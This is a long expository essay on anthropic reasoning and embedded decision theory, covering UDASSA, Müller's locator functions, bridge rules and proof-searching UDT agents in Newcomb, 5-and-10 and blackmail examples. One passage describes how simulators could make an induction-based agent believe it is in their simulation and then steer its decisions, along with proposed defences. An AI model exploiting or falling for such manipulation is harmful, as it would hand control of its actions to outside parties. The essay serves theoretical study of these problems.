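The programmer Hal Finney presented the string version in *UD + ASSA* (2005) as a theory later called UDASSA. UD stands for the universal distribution, which gives a string a weight of roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. ASSA is the "absolute self-selection assumption" that you should think of your present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments, weighted by this distribution.

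These definitions don't refer to a world. The two-part weight comes from Finney's conjecture about which programs are shortest. He strongly suspected that observers like us get most of their weight from programs that first create a universe and then select the observer from it, because a program with the observer hard-wired would be much longer. In the example above, the two-part program has 3,000 bits and the hard-wired one has 100,000. The conjecture is plausible for an agent with many memories, but the shortest program could also mix the two tasks so thoroughly that it can't be separated into a world and a map.

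*Problems with the Universal Distribution* (Finney, 2005) describes a rule of thumb based on a proposal of Dai's. A universe's contribution to an observer-moment's weight is the universe's own weight times the fraction of its resources that the observer-moment uses. An agent that takes up a fraction 2^(−500) of its universe therefore incurs a 500-bit penalty for its address. Finney drew predictions from this rule, including that the universe should not be much bigger than necessary to produce people, and that we should be surprised to be miniaturised minds unless there are correspondingly more of them.

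He also saw a problem with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe splits at every quantum event. An address in such a universe must specify a branch, which could take an enormous number of bits. A single-branch universe has shorter addresses, but its program must contain the outcomes of all the events, unless a short pseudo-random generator produces them. Adding up the weights of the maps partly solves this problem. If an event makes no difference to the agent's trace, the maps to its two outcomes are each one bit longer, but there are two of them, so their total weight is unchanged. Only events that determine whether the agent exists and what it remembers reduce the total weight.

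A less welcome consequence is that exact copies can have very different weights. Suppose 2^40 identical computers in a row run the same agent. Describing the position of a typical computer takes about 40 bits, but describing position 2^39 takes only, say, 15. If the agent learns that it is running either on number 2^39 or on one particular typical computer, it should be practically certain that it is on number 2^39, at odds of 33 million to one, even though the copy on the typical computer would wrongly reach the same conclusion.

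The computer scientist Paul Christiano arrived at a similar view in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*. He conjectured that the probability of an experience falls exponentially with the complexity of specifying the computation behind it. This single measure replaces both a prior over universes and a separate rule for choosing among the observers in them. According to *UDASSA*, a wiki page on the theory's history, Christiano probably reinvented it in 2011, after Dai had given it up for UDT. A UDT agent chooses for all its locations at once, so it doesn't need a probability of being at one rather than another.

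### Müller's locator functions

In *Law without law*, the physicist Markus Müller (2019) made the map an explicit mathematical object. He starts from an observer's state, a finite string of bits that contains all the observer's memories and current observations, and postulates that a form of the universal prior determines which state comes next. The external world appears as a computational process useful for predicting those states. If g(t) is the state of the process at time t, a computable function f_A gives the state of an observer, Alice, as f_A(g(t)). Another function, f_B, does the same for a second observer, Bob. Müller calls these "locator functions". He requires that Bob's string either stay the same or grow by one bit at each step, and that it never stop growing for good.

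Bob's next state now has two probabilities, one from Alice's world through f_B and one from the universal prior given only Bob's string. Müller proves that they converge as the string grows, but they can differ widely while it is short. If Bob's state takes far fewer bits to describe than the laws of Alice's world plus f_B, a program that prints the state and continues arbitrarily has a greater weight than the program that computes the world and locates Bob in it. Müller offers this comparison of lengths only as a reasonable conjecture. He calls a Bob with such a short description a "probabilistic zombie", because what Alice sees happen to him is not what he should expect to experience.

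Müller applies the theory to Boltzmann brains, momentary observers with false memories, created by chance fluctuations in a very large universe. Suppose a universe contains one Bob on a planet and 10^90 fluctuations in exactly the same state, x, which are about to have some very strange experience. If Bob simply counted observers, he would expect to have the strange experience. Müller considers two locator functions for the fluctuations. One is short and scans the universe pseudo-randomly for any observer state, but the probability that it outputs x is tiny. The other searches specifically for x, so it must contain a full description of x. In both cases the fluctuations have negligible weight, however many there are.

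The argument depends on there being a short map to the Bob on the planet, which Müller assumes. If x has 100,000 bits, a universe large enough to produce it by chance has at least about 2^100,000 places, so a plain coordinate for the planet could be as long as one for a fluctuation. A short map therefore needs a shorter way to locate the planet, for example as one that formed soon after a simple beginning.

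A shorter map to the fluctuations than either of Müller's follows the Bob on the planet up to some moment, finds a fluctuation in the same state, and continues from there. It doesn't have to contain x, because it reads x from the planet. If specifying the moment takes 40 bits and describing the jump to the fluctuation takes 60, the fluctuations' future is 2^100 times less probable than the planet's, instead of 2^99,500 times. Bob should still expect life on the planet to go on, and the number of fluctuations still doesn't matter, since the map uses the first one it finds. But his confidence is only as strong as his confidence that the laws of nature won't change at that moment.

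In *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), Müller goes further and denies that an agent is any one of its physical realisations. He identifies the agent with its state, so in his theory there is an answer to what the agent will experience next but not to whether it is "really" on the planet. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) cautions that this result holds only within Müller's theory and does not remove the problem from cosmology. It adds that the participants in a 2026 collaboration between opponents still disagreed about whether the theory is coherent and can resolve such paradoxes.

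### When the map does the agent's work

The two-part weight does not require the map to read anything from the world. Suppose a 10-bit world program does nothing but count. A map can contain S, X and a 200-bit interpreter, ignore the counter, and compute the agent's trace by itself. This map is 100,200 bits long, about a hundredth of the length of the lookup table, because it calculates the entries instead of storing them.

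A much shorter map also exists. It contains the real world's program (1,000 bits), the map to the real computer (2,000 bits) and 20 bits of instructions to run these and ignore the counter. With the 10-bit counter, the pair takes 3,030 bits, which is 30 more than the true pair, so its weight is only about a billion (2^30) times smaller.

This hardly affects prediction, because the pair outputs the same trace as the true pair. Since the weights of all world programs add up to at most 1, the combined weight of all the pairs that use this trick is at most 2^(−20) times the weight of the true pair. But we wanted to know whether a given world runs the agent, and every world has a 3,020-bit map that outputs the agent's trace.

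A fixed limit on the map's length doesn't solve the problem. A limit of 2,500 bits excludes the 3,020-bit map, but a map can still contain any agent whose program and input fit into 2,500 bits. The limit also excludes real agents with long addresses. We could instead accept a map only if it is shorter than the shortest program that outputs the agent's trace without reading any world. In the example, that program is about 3,000 bits long, since we can combine the real world and its map into one program. The 2,000-bit map to the real computer passes, and the map that ignores the counter fails.

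This rule requires the world to supply some of the information about the agent, but it misses simple agents. If an agent's program and input take only 600 bits, a 2,000-bit map to a real computer running it will fail. Müller's zombies arise from a similar comparison. The rule is also uncomputable, because no algorithm can find the length of the shortest program for every output. We can search for shorter programs but can't, in general, prove that none exists, so we can't confirm that a map has passed.

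A world can also contain information about the agent without running the agent's computation. Suppose the real world contains a disk with S and X on it, and nobody ever runs S on X. A map can find the disk, read it, and run S on X using the 200-bit interpreter. If finding and reading the disk takes 2,000 bits, the map's complexity is 2,200 bits and it passes, even though only the map runs the agent.

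A limit on the map's running time excludes this case if we require the map to decode each configuration of the world from scratch. Otherwise, the map could store results between readings and advance S by one step each time, which takes almost no time. To output the agent's 500,000th step from scratch, the map for the disk must run S for 500,000 steps, whereas the map for the computer only has to read the memory. With a limit of, say, 10,000 steps per reading, only the map for the computer passes.

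The time limit has drawbacks of its own. A map can no longer find the agent by searching the universe for a certain kind of object, so it must contain explicit coordinates, which may be much longer than the search instructions. An agent that decides in fewer than 10,000 steps can still run entirely inside the map. If we lower the limit to exclude such agents, we also exclude real agents whose memory is slow to decode, for instance because it is encrypted. The time limit should apply only to the map, because penalizing the running time of the whole pair would put a physical universe at a disadvantage, since it must also compute everything around the agent.

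### A program that runs all programs

A short program can run every program. In round k, it starts the k-th program and advances each of the first k programs by one step. No program has to finish before the next one starts, so each eventually gets as many steps as it needs. Suppose this program is 200 bits long. As a world, it contains every agent with every possible input, and every computable universe. Without a penalty for the complexity of the map that locates the agent in the world, an agent would have to prefer this program to a 1,000-bit physics, whatever the agent had observed.

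Counting the map's bits corrects this. To reach the real computer, the map must first specify which of the programs is the 1,000-bit universe, which takes about 1,000 bits. It then needs perhaps 50 bits to find that program's record and the usual 2,000 bits to find the computer. Adding the 200 bits for the program that runs everything gives 3,250 bits, compared with 3,000 for the direct route, so the pair's weight is 2^250 times smaller. The same holds for any other universe, so the program that runs everything makes nearly the same relative predictions as the universal prior. The bits that distinguish one hypothesis from another are now in the map. *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* makes the same point about a universe that contains one copy of every possible thing, where locating you takes as much information as describing you.

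The two kinds of limit give different results for this program. Its map to the agent has 3,050 bits, more than the 3,000 needed to produce the agent without a world, so under the length rule the agent counts as absent. The rule treats the program like the counter because neither supplies any information about the agent. But unlike the counter, this program carries out the agent's computation, and a fast map can read the steps from its memory, so under the time limit the agent counts as present. The difference doesn't matter to a predictor, but it matters to a UDT agent, because the agent's choice affects the program's run wherever S occurs in it.

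### Objections to bridge rules

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel call the maps "bridge rules". For an agent with fixed channels, such as AIXI, a bridge rule has to translate physical quantities into observations, such as a camera's pixel values, and translate the agent's actions back into physics. Kosoy and Appel argue in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* that this makes bridge rules a poor foundation for a theory of agents, and they replace the rules with a construction called the bridge transform.

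Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rule probably takes more bits than the laws of physics, as in the example above, where it takes 2,000 and the laws take 1,000. We preferred short programs because the world seems to follow simple laws, but most of the program's length now comes from the bridge rule. They argue that this matters because practical algorithms can do much worse than Solomonoff induction, which learns a rule of a few thousand bits after relatively few mistakes. For Thompson sampling, a standard method of learning by trial and error, one known bound on the learning time grows with the square of the number of bits to be learned. Adding the bridge rule in the example triples the length of the hypothesis, which would multiply that bound by nine. In a game where the agent has to guess a password, each extra digit multiplies the number of possibilities by ten.

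They add that, before seeing any data, such an agent finds it about as plausible that it is a random clump of dust as that it is a robot, because a bridge rule for the clump is about as short. Most clumps of dust have short maps that output nonsense, and the agent needs data to rule them out. This is compatible with the example, where the dust cloud has a long address because a cloud that matches all the data is extremely rare.

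Another objection is that bridge rules privilege events that are simple to describe in terms of the observer's observations. "All the pixels are black" is a short condition on observations but a long one in terms of particles. A map can therefore follow the ordinary bridge rule until all the pixels are black and output something completely different afterwards, with perhaps 50 extra bits in its description. An agent of AIXI's type must take such hypotheses seriously, so it is unsure what will happen when someone throws a towel over its camera. This doubt has no physical basis, since a towel on a camera doesn't change the laws of nature. The map that jumps from Bob's planet to a fluctuation depends on the same weakness, and its description is shorter if the jump comes at a moment that is easy to describe in terms of Bob's observations.

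Kosoy and Appel's most serious objection concerns simulations. A hypothetical universe might contain a simulation of the agent's surroundings, built so that the agent's observations are very easy to read out. If the universe's laws take 1,000 bits and its bridge rule takes 800, the pair takes 1,800 bits and outweighs the true pair by a factor of 2^1,200. As long as the simulation matches reality, no observation counts against this hypothesis. The agent becomes almost certain that it is in the simulation, and whoever controls the simulation can influence the agent's decisions by making the simulation depart from reality later. Penalizing long maps doesn't help, because the simulation's advantage comes from its short map.

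*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers a penalty on running time as a defence, since a simulation needs a universe around it. Its author doubts that this would work, because a hypothesis could use abstract reasoning about the simulators instead of computing their universe step by step. A commenter replied that such a hypothesis would still have to simulate the simulators to predict what they would do. Another commenter proposed letting hypotheses refer to the agent's source code while adding almost nothing to their length. A rule like "find the place where this code exists" would then be short, and the true hypothesis could be about as short as the simulated ones. But maps that run the agent themselves could also include the code with almost no added length, so including S would no longer count against them.

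### The choice of universal machine

A different universal machine could reverse the comparison between the true pair and the simulated one if translating programs between the two machines takes more than 1,200 bits. In an extreme case, we could give a machine a single instruction that outputs the agent's entire trace. The machine would still be universal, but a map consisting of only that instruction would read the agent out of every world and be shorter than the map to the real computer.

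Finney hoped that one machine would someday turn out to be the obvious standard, but admitted that this might sound unlikely. Müller works with the priors of all universal machines at once and relies on what they agree on in the long run. This is enough for his convergence theorem, but it doesn't settle which of two maps is shorter for an agent that has to act now on finite data.

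## Proving what the world does if the agent acts: location by logical dependence

An agent can try to prove, from the text of the world program, what the world will return if the agent returns a given output. If the result varies with the output, the agent is present in the sense that matters for a decision, even if nobody has determined where. With state diagrams, traces and decoding maps, we look for the agent in the world first, and finding a match doesn't tell us what would change there if the agent chose differently.

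### An agent that searches for proofs

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, gave this idea an exact form. The world is a program, world(), that returns the utility of what happens in it. The agent is a program, agent(), that returns an integer standing for an action, and world() calls it. Neither program takes an input or uses chance. The agent has the source code of both programs, including its own, which it can refer to by *quining*, a technique for writing a program that can reconstruct its own text. It proceeds in two steps:

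1. It goes through all formal proofs up to a fixed maximum length and collects every theorem of the form "agent() = A implies world() = U".
2. It picks the theorem with the largest U and returns the A in it.

The proofs can use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which also covers facts about programs once we code the programs as numbers. If the search finds no suitable theorem, the agent returns some default action. The agent always halts, because there are only finitely many proofs below the limit. An agent that simulated the world instead would never halt, because each simulation would reach the call to agent() and have to start another simulation inside it.

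Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts 1,000 dollars in one box, and puts a million in a second box only if it predicts that the agent will leave the 1,000 behind. Action 1 is to take only the second box, and action 2 is to take both.

```
1   world():
2       box1 ← 1,000
3       box2 ← 0 if agent() = 2, otherwise 1,000,000
4       return box2 + (box1 if agent() = 2, otherwise 0)
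```

In line 3 the predictor runs the agent to predict its choice, and in line 4 the agent makes its real choice. If agent() = 1, line 3 puts 1,000,000 in box2, line 4 adds nothing, and world() returns 1,000,000. If agent() = 2, line 3 leaves box2 empty, line 4 adds 1,000, and world() returns 1,000. Both of these implications have short proofs that use only the text of world(), not the agent's code. The agent compares the two payoffs and returns 1.

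One of the two theorems has a false assumption, since agent() has only one value. In logic, "P implies Q" is true whenever P is false. If the agent returns 1, "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000" is true only in this empty sense. Slepnev's main point is that the theorem the agent acts on can't be empty in this way. Suppose the agent acts on "agent() = A implies world() = U". By returning A, it makes the assumption true. Peano arithmetic can prove any true statement about what a halting program returns, which Nesov (2010) also uses in *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control*. It can therefore prove agent() = A and, with the theorem, world() = U. If world() returned a different value V, arithmetic could also prove world() = V and would contradict itself. So if arithmetic is consistent, world() returns U.

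Consistency also prevents the agent from acting on misleading consequences of the false assumption that agent() = 2. Because the assumption is false, arithmetic can refute it, and can therefore prove that it implies anything, including "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000,000,000". If the agent found this theorem, it would return 2, making agent() = 2 both true and refutable, which is impossible if arithmetic is consistent. Any refutation must therefore be too long for the agent to find and use.

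The direct way to refute agent() = 2 is to go through the agent's run, which includes checking every proof up to the limit. A quicker argument would be that the agent has found a theorem that an action yields a million, and that there is no theorem that any action yields more. This assumes that arithmetic is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

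For the same reason, the agent won't normally find two different payoffs for one action. If it proved both "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000" and "agent() = 2 implies world() = 2,000", it could conclude in a few more steps that agent() is not 2, and then prove any payoff for that action. Each action therefore seems to have one definite consequence, although all but one are logically impossible.

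This doesn't guarantee that the consequences assigned to the rejected actions are correct. One commenter described a world that returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and an agent whose adviser is nearly certain that action 1 yields 1 and action 2 yields 5. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. Read as implications, both of the adviser's statements are true, the first because the agent didn't take action 1 and the second because action 2 did yield 5. Checking whether the statements are true therefore can't reveal that the advice is bad, which is why the agent needs proofs. Even a valid proof can mislead the agent if the implication holds only because the agent doesn't take the action (a *spurious proof*).

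### Control without a control variable

Another commenter noted that the Newcomb program doesn't require any proofs. The agent could replace each call to agent() with the constant 1, run the result, do the same with 2, and pick the number that gave the better result. Slepnev agreed that his method adds little in this case. It has an advantage when the world runs the agent under another name, as in a variant that Nesov (2010) describes in *Controlling Constant Programs*.

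In Nesov's setup, world() is a *constant program*, meaning that it takes no parameters. An ordinary control problem has a control variable, such as the position of a valve, and a function from that variable to the result. We can replace the calls to agent() with the agent's code, which is also a constant program, so the calls aren't a control variable even though they look like one. After the replacement, no part of the program's text stands for the agent's choice, and the code alone determines what world() returns.

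In one sense, the agent can still control this number. It can't work out in advance what agent() returns, but it can make "agent() = A" true by returning A. If it has proved that agent() = A implies world() = U, then returning A makes world() = U true too.

Nesov's variant, world2(), differs from world() only in its third line, where the predictor runs a program called agent2(). This program computes the same output as agent() but doesn't otherwise resemble it:

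```
3       box2 ← 0 if agent2() = 2, otherwise 1,000,000
```

An agent that searches the program's text for its own name finds only the call in line 4. It treats the content of box2 as a fixed amount b and calculates that action 1 yields b and action 2 yields b + 1,000, so it returns 2 and takes both boxes. Since agent2() also returns 2, b is 0 and the agent gets 1,000. The proof-searching agent does better if it can prove agent() = agent2(). It then derives that agent() = 1 implies agent2() = 1, a full box2 and a payoff of 1,000,000, and that agent() = 2 implies a payoff of 1,000. It therefore returns 1.

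The agent has taken both copies into account, although no step of its algorithm looks for copies. The method would also work if line 4 called agent1() and the agent knew its own code as agent3(). The text of the world would then not mention the agent, but the agent could still prove that all three programs return the same value.

Nesov thinks an explicit parameter can do harm. If someone writes the world as world3(action), with agent2() still making the prediction, the agent may overlook the prediction because the parameter seems to capture all of its influence. He recommends replacing the parameter with agent() and then deriving all the dependencies from scratch. Until the agent has proved something about them, it has no particular location in the world and is "nowhere and everywhere". He calls its influence *ambient control*, because the agent exerts it wherever facts about its output make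 a difference.

The agent needs to prove agent() = agent2() by comparing how the programs work, without relying on their outputs. Both programs halt, so running them and comparing the results would also prove they are equal, but that proof would include the agent's entire search. *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* (2012) divides the work between a "simulator", which runs pieces of code for a limited number of steps, and a "correlator", which looks for proofs that two pieces of code have the same structure. With only a simulator, the agent can't finish running a copy of itself, so it treats the prediction as an unknown and takes both boxes. The correlator lets it connect the prediction with its own choice.

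A commenter objected that comparing source code isn't enough, because an agent should be able to prove f() + g() = g() + f() even if it is too weak to run f() or g(), and that proof needs the laws of addition. The proposal's author derived the required law by comparing recursive definitions, but conceded that the agent would then have to work with code that doesn't occur in the world program. Recognising copies in general therefore seems to require a general theorem prover.

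*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) compares this method with a version of UDT that uses a graph of causal and logical connections. To draw the graph, someone must first recognise every copy of the agent, even one written in another programming language or in deliberately obscured code. In the proof-based version, finding the copies is part of the proof, and the decision algorithm only has to check proofs.

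Their algorithm chooses a policy, a mapping from inputs to outputs like the one in UDT1.1, and tries the possible outcomes from best to worst. In one of their examples, a researcher has the agent's source code and can predict it perfectly. He considers blackmailing the agent with a virus that will cost it 150 million dollars unless it pays him 100 million, but he goes ahead only if he is confident that it will pay. The best outcome for the agent is losing nothing. The algorithm finds no proof that paying leads to this outcome, because an agent that pays gets blackmailed. It finds a proof that refusing does, because the instance of the agent in the researcher's prediction would refuse too. The agent therefore refuses.

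### Finding inputs and outputs in physics

All these programs still contain a call to something that computes the agent's output, but a program for physics contains only laws and an initial state. Slepnev addressed the physics case in a debate about *naturalized induction*, the attempt to find a counterpart of Solomonoff induction for agents inside the world. His critics suspected that UDT assumes the world is already divided into an environment and an agent with fixed inputs and outputs.

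Slepnev replied with the example of a cellular automaton containing a computer whose operating system runs the agent program. The agent doesn't know what transistors are, but it has a description of itself, with inputs and outputs, in some high-level language. It looks for theorems of the form "if the agent program implements this mapping from inputs to outputs, the world program behaves in that way". While trying to prove one, it may notice that it can interpret some events in the automaton as inputs and others as outputs, and that the outputs depend on the inputs exactly as they do in the agent program. It would thus find the transistors while proving something about the world's behaviour. If there were several copies with different inputs, it could find and coordinate them all.

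Dai agreed with this account. Another participant added that the automaton might start from a simple pattern and produce a structure equivalent to the agent only after running for a long time.

With this method, the agent doesn't need a bridge rule as part of its hypothesis. A proof may use such a rule, but the agent doesn't have to assign it a probability. The rule only has to support a valid proof. Requiring a proof also stops lookup tables from linking the agent to an unrelated program. If a world program counts to 100 and returns the last number, relabelling its states can't make that number depend on the agent.

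However, the proofs might be enormous. A proof that the automaton runs the agent must establish that the computer exists, which means following the automaton from its initial state to the moment of the decision. A step-by-step proof needs at least one line for each step the automaton takes. General laws can shorten some arguments, just as conservation of energy can save a physicist from tracking every particle, but it is doubtful that they could be used to derive the wiring of a particular computer from the initial state of a universe.

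The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. There are 2^1,000, or about 10^301, bit strings of length 1,000, so an agent can't test them all even if the proof it needs is that short. One commenter thought that enumerating proofs would be too slow even for the Newcomb program. Slepnev accepted that the method was "completely impractical" and suggested that a more realistic agent might accept proofs from outside, such as from books on game theory, instead of finding them itself. Soares and Fallenstein treat their version, which has no length limit, as a definition of the best policy. Running it would require a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program halts.

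### A dependence instead of a place

The search produces a list of outputs with their payoffs, which doesn't always show whether the agent is in the world. Suppose one program runs agent(), discards the result and returns 7, and another returns 7 without running anything. In both cases the agent can prove that the world returns 7 whatever the agent does. A decision-maker can ignore the difference because it can't affect either result. But only the first program embeds the agent, so the proof search doesn't answer Soares's question about what embedding is.

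The method also accounts only for what the agent returns, not for how the agent computes it. In Soares's Heating Up game, the prizes survive only if the agent does little computing, and assuming a different output doesn't determine how much heat the agent gives off. Slepnev restricts his claim to worlds that depend only on the agent's return value. If world() can inspect the agent's source code or count its steps, it can penalise that agent whatever it returns, so no agent does well in every such world.

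A game devised by Slepnev and discussed by Soares and Fallenstein shows a less obvious limit. A human and a proof-searching agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the sum is at most 10, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor, so he writes 9 and trusts the agent to foresee this. The agent simulates him, proves that he writes 9 whatever the agent writes, and writes 1.

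Under the proof criterion, the human's number doesn't depend on the agent. But he chose 9 because of a correct belief about how such agents decide, and he might have written 5 if he had expected the agent to insist on 5. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor ends up with less money. The case also raises the question of whether a location criterion should count a correct general belief about the agent's algorithm as a trace of the agent in the world.

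### From one world program to the universal prior

So far the agent has known which program is its world. With the universal prior it must consider all programs at once. If u(p) is the utility of program p's run, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ℓ(p) is the program's length, then the agent's expected utility is

EU = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) · u(p), summed over all world programs p.

No algorithm can compute this sum in general, but the agent doesn't have to. In Nesov's general version of the method, any number that axioms define can replace the world's output, because the agent only proves statements about it. Abram Demski proposed using statements of the form "agent() = A implies an expected utility of at least q" in the discussion of *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2017), a post by Slepnev, writing as cousin_it. The agent searches for proofs of such statements for a limited time,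 then takes the action with the highest q it has proved.

An invented example with three programs shows how this works. Other programs make up the remaining weight of 1/8, and the agent can't prove anything about them.

| Program | Weight | Utility if agent() = 1 | Utility if agent() = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1/2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| P2 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| P3 | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent has time only for proofs about P1 and P2. Since the other programs can't contribute less than zero, it gets lower bounds of 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45 for action 1 and 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 for action 2, and chooses action 1. If it also had time for P3, the bound for action 2 would rise to 0.525, and the agent would choose action 2.

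If the axioms are true, the agent gets at least the utility it has proved for its chosen action, because taking the action makes the theorem's assumption true. But the agent may reject a better action only because that action's good consequences need longer proofs.

This extension needs a utility function on programs, which Demski calls non-obvious. Slepnev (2011), in *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT*, notes how hard it would be to detect humans, or even paperclips, in the execution history of an arbitrary physics. He suggests instead asking the agent to make certain bit strings more probable under the universal prior. The prior is a fixed mathematical object, as is the output of a constant program, but if some of the programs that print strings contain the agent, its choice can still affect which strings they print.

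Defining utility in terms of what the agent perceives would bring back the location problem, because we would have to specify which events in a world program are the agent's perceptions and what happens when something copies them. Slepnev and Nesov tried to define a UDT agent with this kind of utility function and failed.

Defining utility in terms of objects in the world has a similar difficulty. In *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, Kosoy considers utility functions based on the model of reality that humans are born with or acquire in early childhood, which is mostly about people and their relationships. A UDT agent with such a function would care about anything that a simple decoding turns into one of the model's concepts. The agent no longer needs a decoding map to locate itself, but its utility function still needs maps to locate the things it values, and a penalty for complex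 maps.

The utility function must also be bounded. The largest number that an n-bit program can return grows faster than any computable function of n, so a weight of 2^(−n) shrinks far too slowly to offset it. If utility can grow along with these numbers, the weighted sum of utilities is infinite or undefined. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) studies this question for a broad class of priors, which assign every computable hypothesis a probability above some computable positive bound.

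If world() never halts, "world() = U" is false for every U, even though the universe it computes may contain everything the agent cares about. One remedy is to assign each step t a value between 0 and 1, multiply it by 1/(t(t + 1)), and define utility as the sum. These factors add up to 1 over an infinite run, and everything after step 999,999 contributes at most a millionth. A proof about a finite part of the run then gives a lower bound on the utility of the whole, and the agent doesn't have to determine whether the program halts. But any fixed weighting of this kind makes sufficiently late events nearly worthless, which is a substantial preference to adopt for technical reasons.

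Finally, the agent needs proofs short enough to find for many worlds instead of one. A general theorem can cover infinitely many programs, but the agent will never have proofs about all programs. One commenter proposed letting the agent use unproved assumptions. It would look for theorems of the form "X and agent() = A together imply world() = U" and give less weight to those with a longer X. Slepnev noticed that X could be a false statement such as 0 = 1, which is short and implies every payoff. Assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements is a more promising way to handle the programs the agent has no proofs about.

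### How the world program is written

The proof search gives different results for different descriptions of the same world. The following table shows the payoffs the agent can prove from three versions of the Newcomb program: the original, one with the prediction in line 3 already worked out, and one with the whole program worked out.

| Text of the world program | Payoff if agent() = 1 | Payoff if agent() = 2 |
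|---|---|---|
| original | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| line 3 replaced by "box2 ← 1,000,000" | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| everything replaced by "return 1,000,000" | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

For an agent that returns 1, all three programs return 1,000,000, and Peano arithmetic can prove that their outputs are equal. But an agent that starts from the original text takes one box, an agent that starts from the text with the finished prediction takes both, and an agent that starts from the constant is indifferent. Every program that halts has the same output as a program that just prints the answer, and the answer alone contains no information about what it depends on. So logical dependence is a relation between the agent and a definition of the world's value, not between the agent and the value itself. Nesov accepts this: "Details of the definitions matter, not only what they define."

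In the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev points out that the agent doesn't need to be told where its copies are and can unscramble a rewritten world program if it can prove that the new version is equivalent to the original. The rewriting must not settle what the agent returns. Renaming variables or replacing agent() with agent2() meets this condition. But someone who replaces the prediction with the number 1,000,000 must already have determined what the agent returns, and if the agent then reads the new text and takes both boxes, the stored prediction is wrong.

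The criterion is therefore well defined only for a particular world program text, set of axioms and limit on proof length. The universal prior includes every text but doesn't weight them equally. A program that replaces a physical predictor's answer with a stored one needs extra instructions to find the predictor and overwrite its result. If these take 300 bits, the altered world has 2^300 times less weight than the unaltered one. Constant programs are much shorter than any program that simulates physics, so they have far more weight, but they add the same amount to the expected utility of every action and so don't affect the agent's choice.

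## Misleading proofs of dependence, and attempts to exclude them

An agent that looks for logical dependence compares several actions but takes only one. *Embedded Agency* notes that this makes it unclear what it means for the agent to choose an action better than the rest. The proof-searching agent compares actions by proving what each would lead to, but its proofs about the actions it rejects may be spurious.

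### The choice between 5 and 10 dollars

The standard example is the 5-and-10 problem. The agent can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and the world returns the value of the note:

```
1   world():
2       if agent() = 5: return 5
3       if agent() = 10: return 10
```

The agent should take the 10, and the text of world() is enough to prove what each note yields. But suppose the agent first finds a proof of "agent() = 10 implies world() = 0" and stops looking. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5. That makes "agent() = 10" false, so the implication the agent relied on is true. The agent can't learn of the mistake from experience, because it never takes the 10.

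The mistake is therefore consistent with everything the agent knows. We can explain where such a proof could come from using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in the 1950s. Let X be any statement about whole numbers or programs. Löb's theorem says that if Peano arithmetic can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X. Arithmetic can therefore prove this conditional only for statements that it can prove anyway, which is surprising because the conditional means only that a proof of X in arithmetic can be trusted. If X is "0 = 1", the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

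*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) uses Löb's theorem to show how an agent's own reasoning can lead it to take the 5. For each action, the agent goes down a list of possible payoffs and records the first one that arithmetic proves the action leads to. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. A halting oracle can determine whether each proof exists, because a program that searches for a proof halts exactly when there is one.

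Suppose the agent's list for the 5 begins with a payoff of 5, and its list for the 10 begins with a payoff of 0. Let X be the statement "agent() = 5". The argument has five steps:

1. Assume that arithmetic proves X. Then it also proves that agent() is not 10.
2. A false assumption implies anything, so arithmetic proves "agent() = 10 implies world() = 0".
3. The agent asks about a payoff of 0 first when it considers the 10, so it records 0.
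4. For the 5, it asks about a payoff of 5 first. This follows from the text of world(), so it records 5.
5. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the 5, and X is true.

Arithmetic can carry out this whole argument, because the argument only concerns the code of two programs. It can therefore prove "if X is provable, then X is true". By Löb's theorem, it can then prove X itself, without assuming that X is provable. Arithmetic proves only true statements, so the agent takes the 5.

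Step 3 goes from "a proof exists" to "the agent acts on it", which requires that arithmetic can prove which proof the agent would find first. Without this requirement, the same argument would also prove that the agent takes the 10, and arithmetic would be inconsistent. Benson-Tilsen concludes that it is dangerous for a proof-searching agent to know its own search order.

His theorem gives an exact condition for this example. Leaving ties aside, the agent takes the 5 if the first payoff it tries for the 10 is lower than both 5 and the first payoff it tries for the 5. Otherwise, it takes the 10, but possibly for a bad reason. For example, if it tries 0 first for the 5 and 3 first for the 10, it does so because of a spurious proof that the 5 yields nothing.

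Slepnev's original agent, which collects all theorems up to a fixed proof length, avoids spurious ones if the limit is high enough to include the natural theorem for each action. But *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* points out that the limit is a "magic constant" that nobody can derive from the world program alone. If the limit is too low, the agent may miss a natural proof. Without a limit, the agent has to stop searching at some point, and the last proof it found may be spurious.

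### A proof searcher that misleads the agent

Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, made the worry precise with an agent that receives a proof from another program, Q. The agent acts on the proof only after checking that it is valid:

```
1   world():
2       if agent(Q()) = 5: return 5
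3       return 10

4   agent(P):
5       if P is a valid proof, for some a and u, that
            agent(Q()) = a implies world() = u, and
            agent(Q()) ≠ a implies world() ≤ u:
6           return a
7       otherwise decide in some other way
```

A proof of the kind described in line 5 shows that a is the best action, because every other action yields at most u. The statement refers to the proof by naming the program that produces it. If the statement had to contain the proof, the proof would have to be longer than itself.

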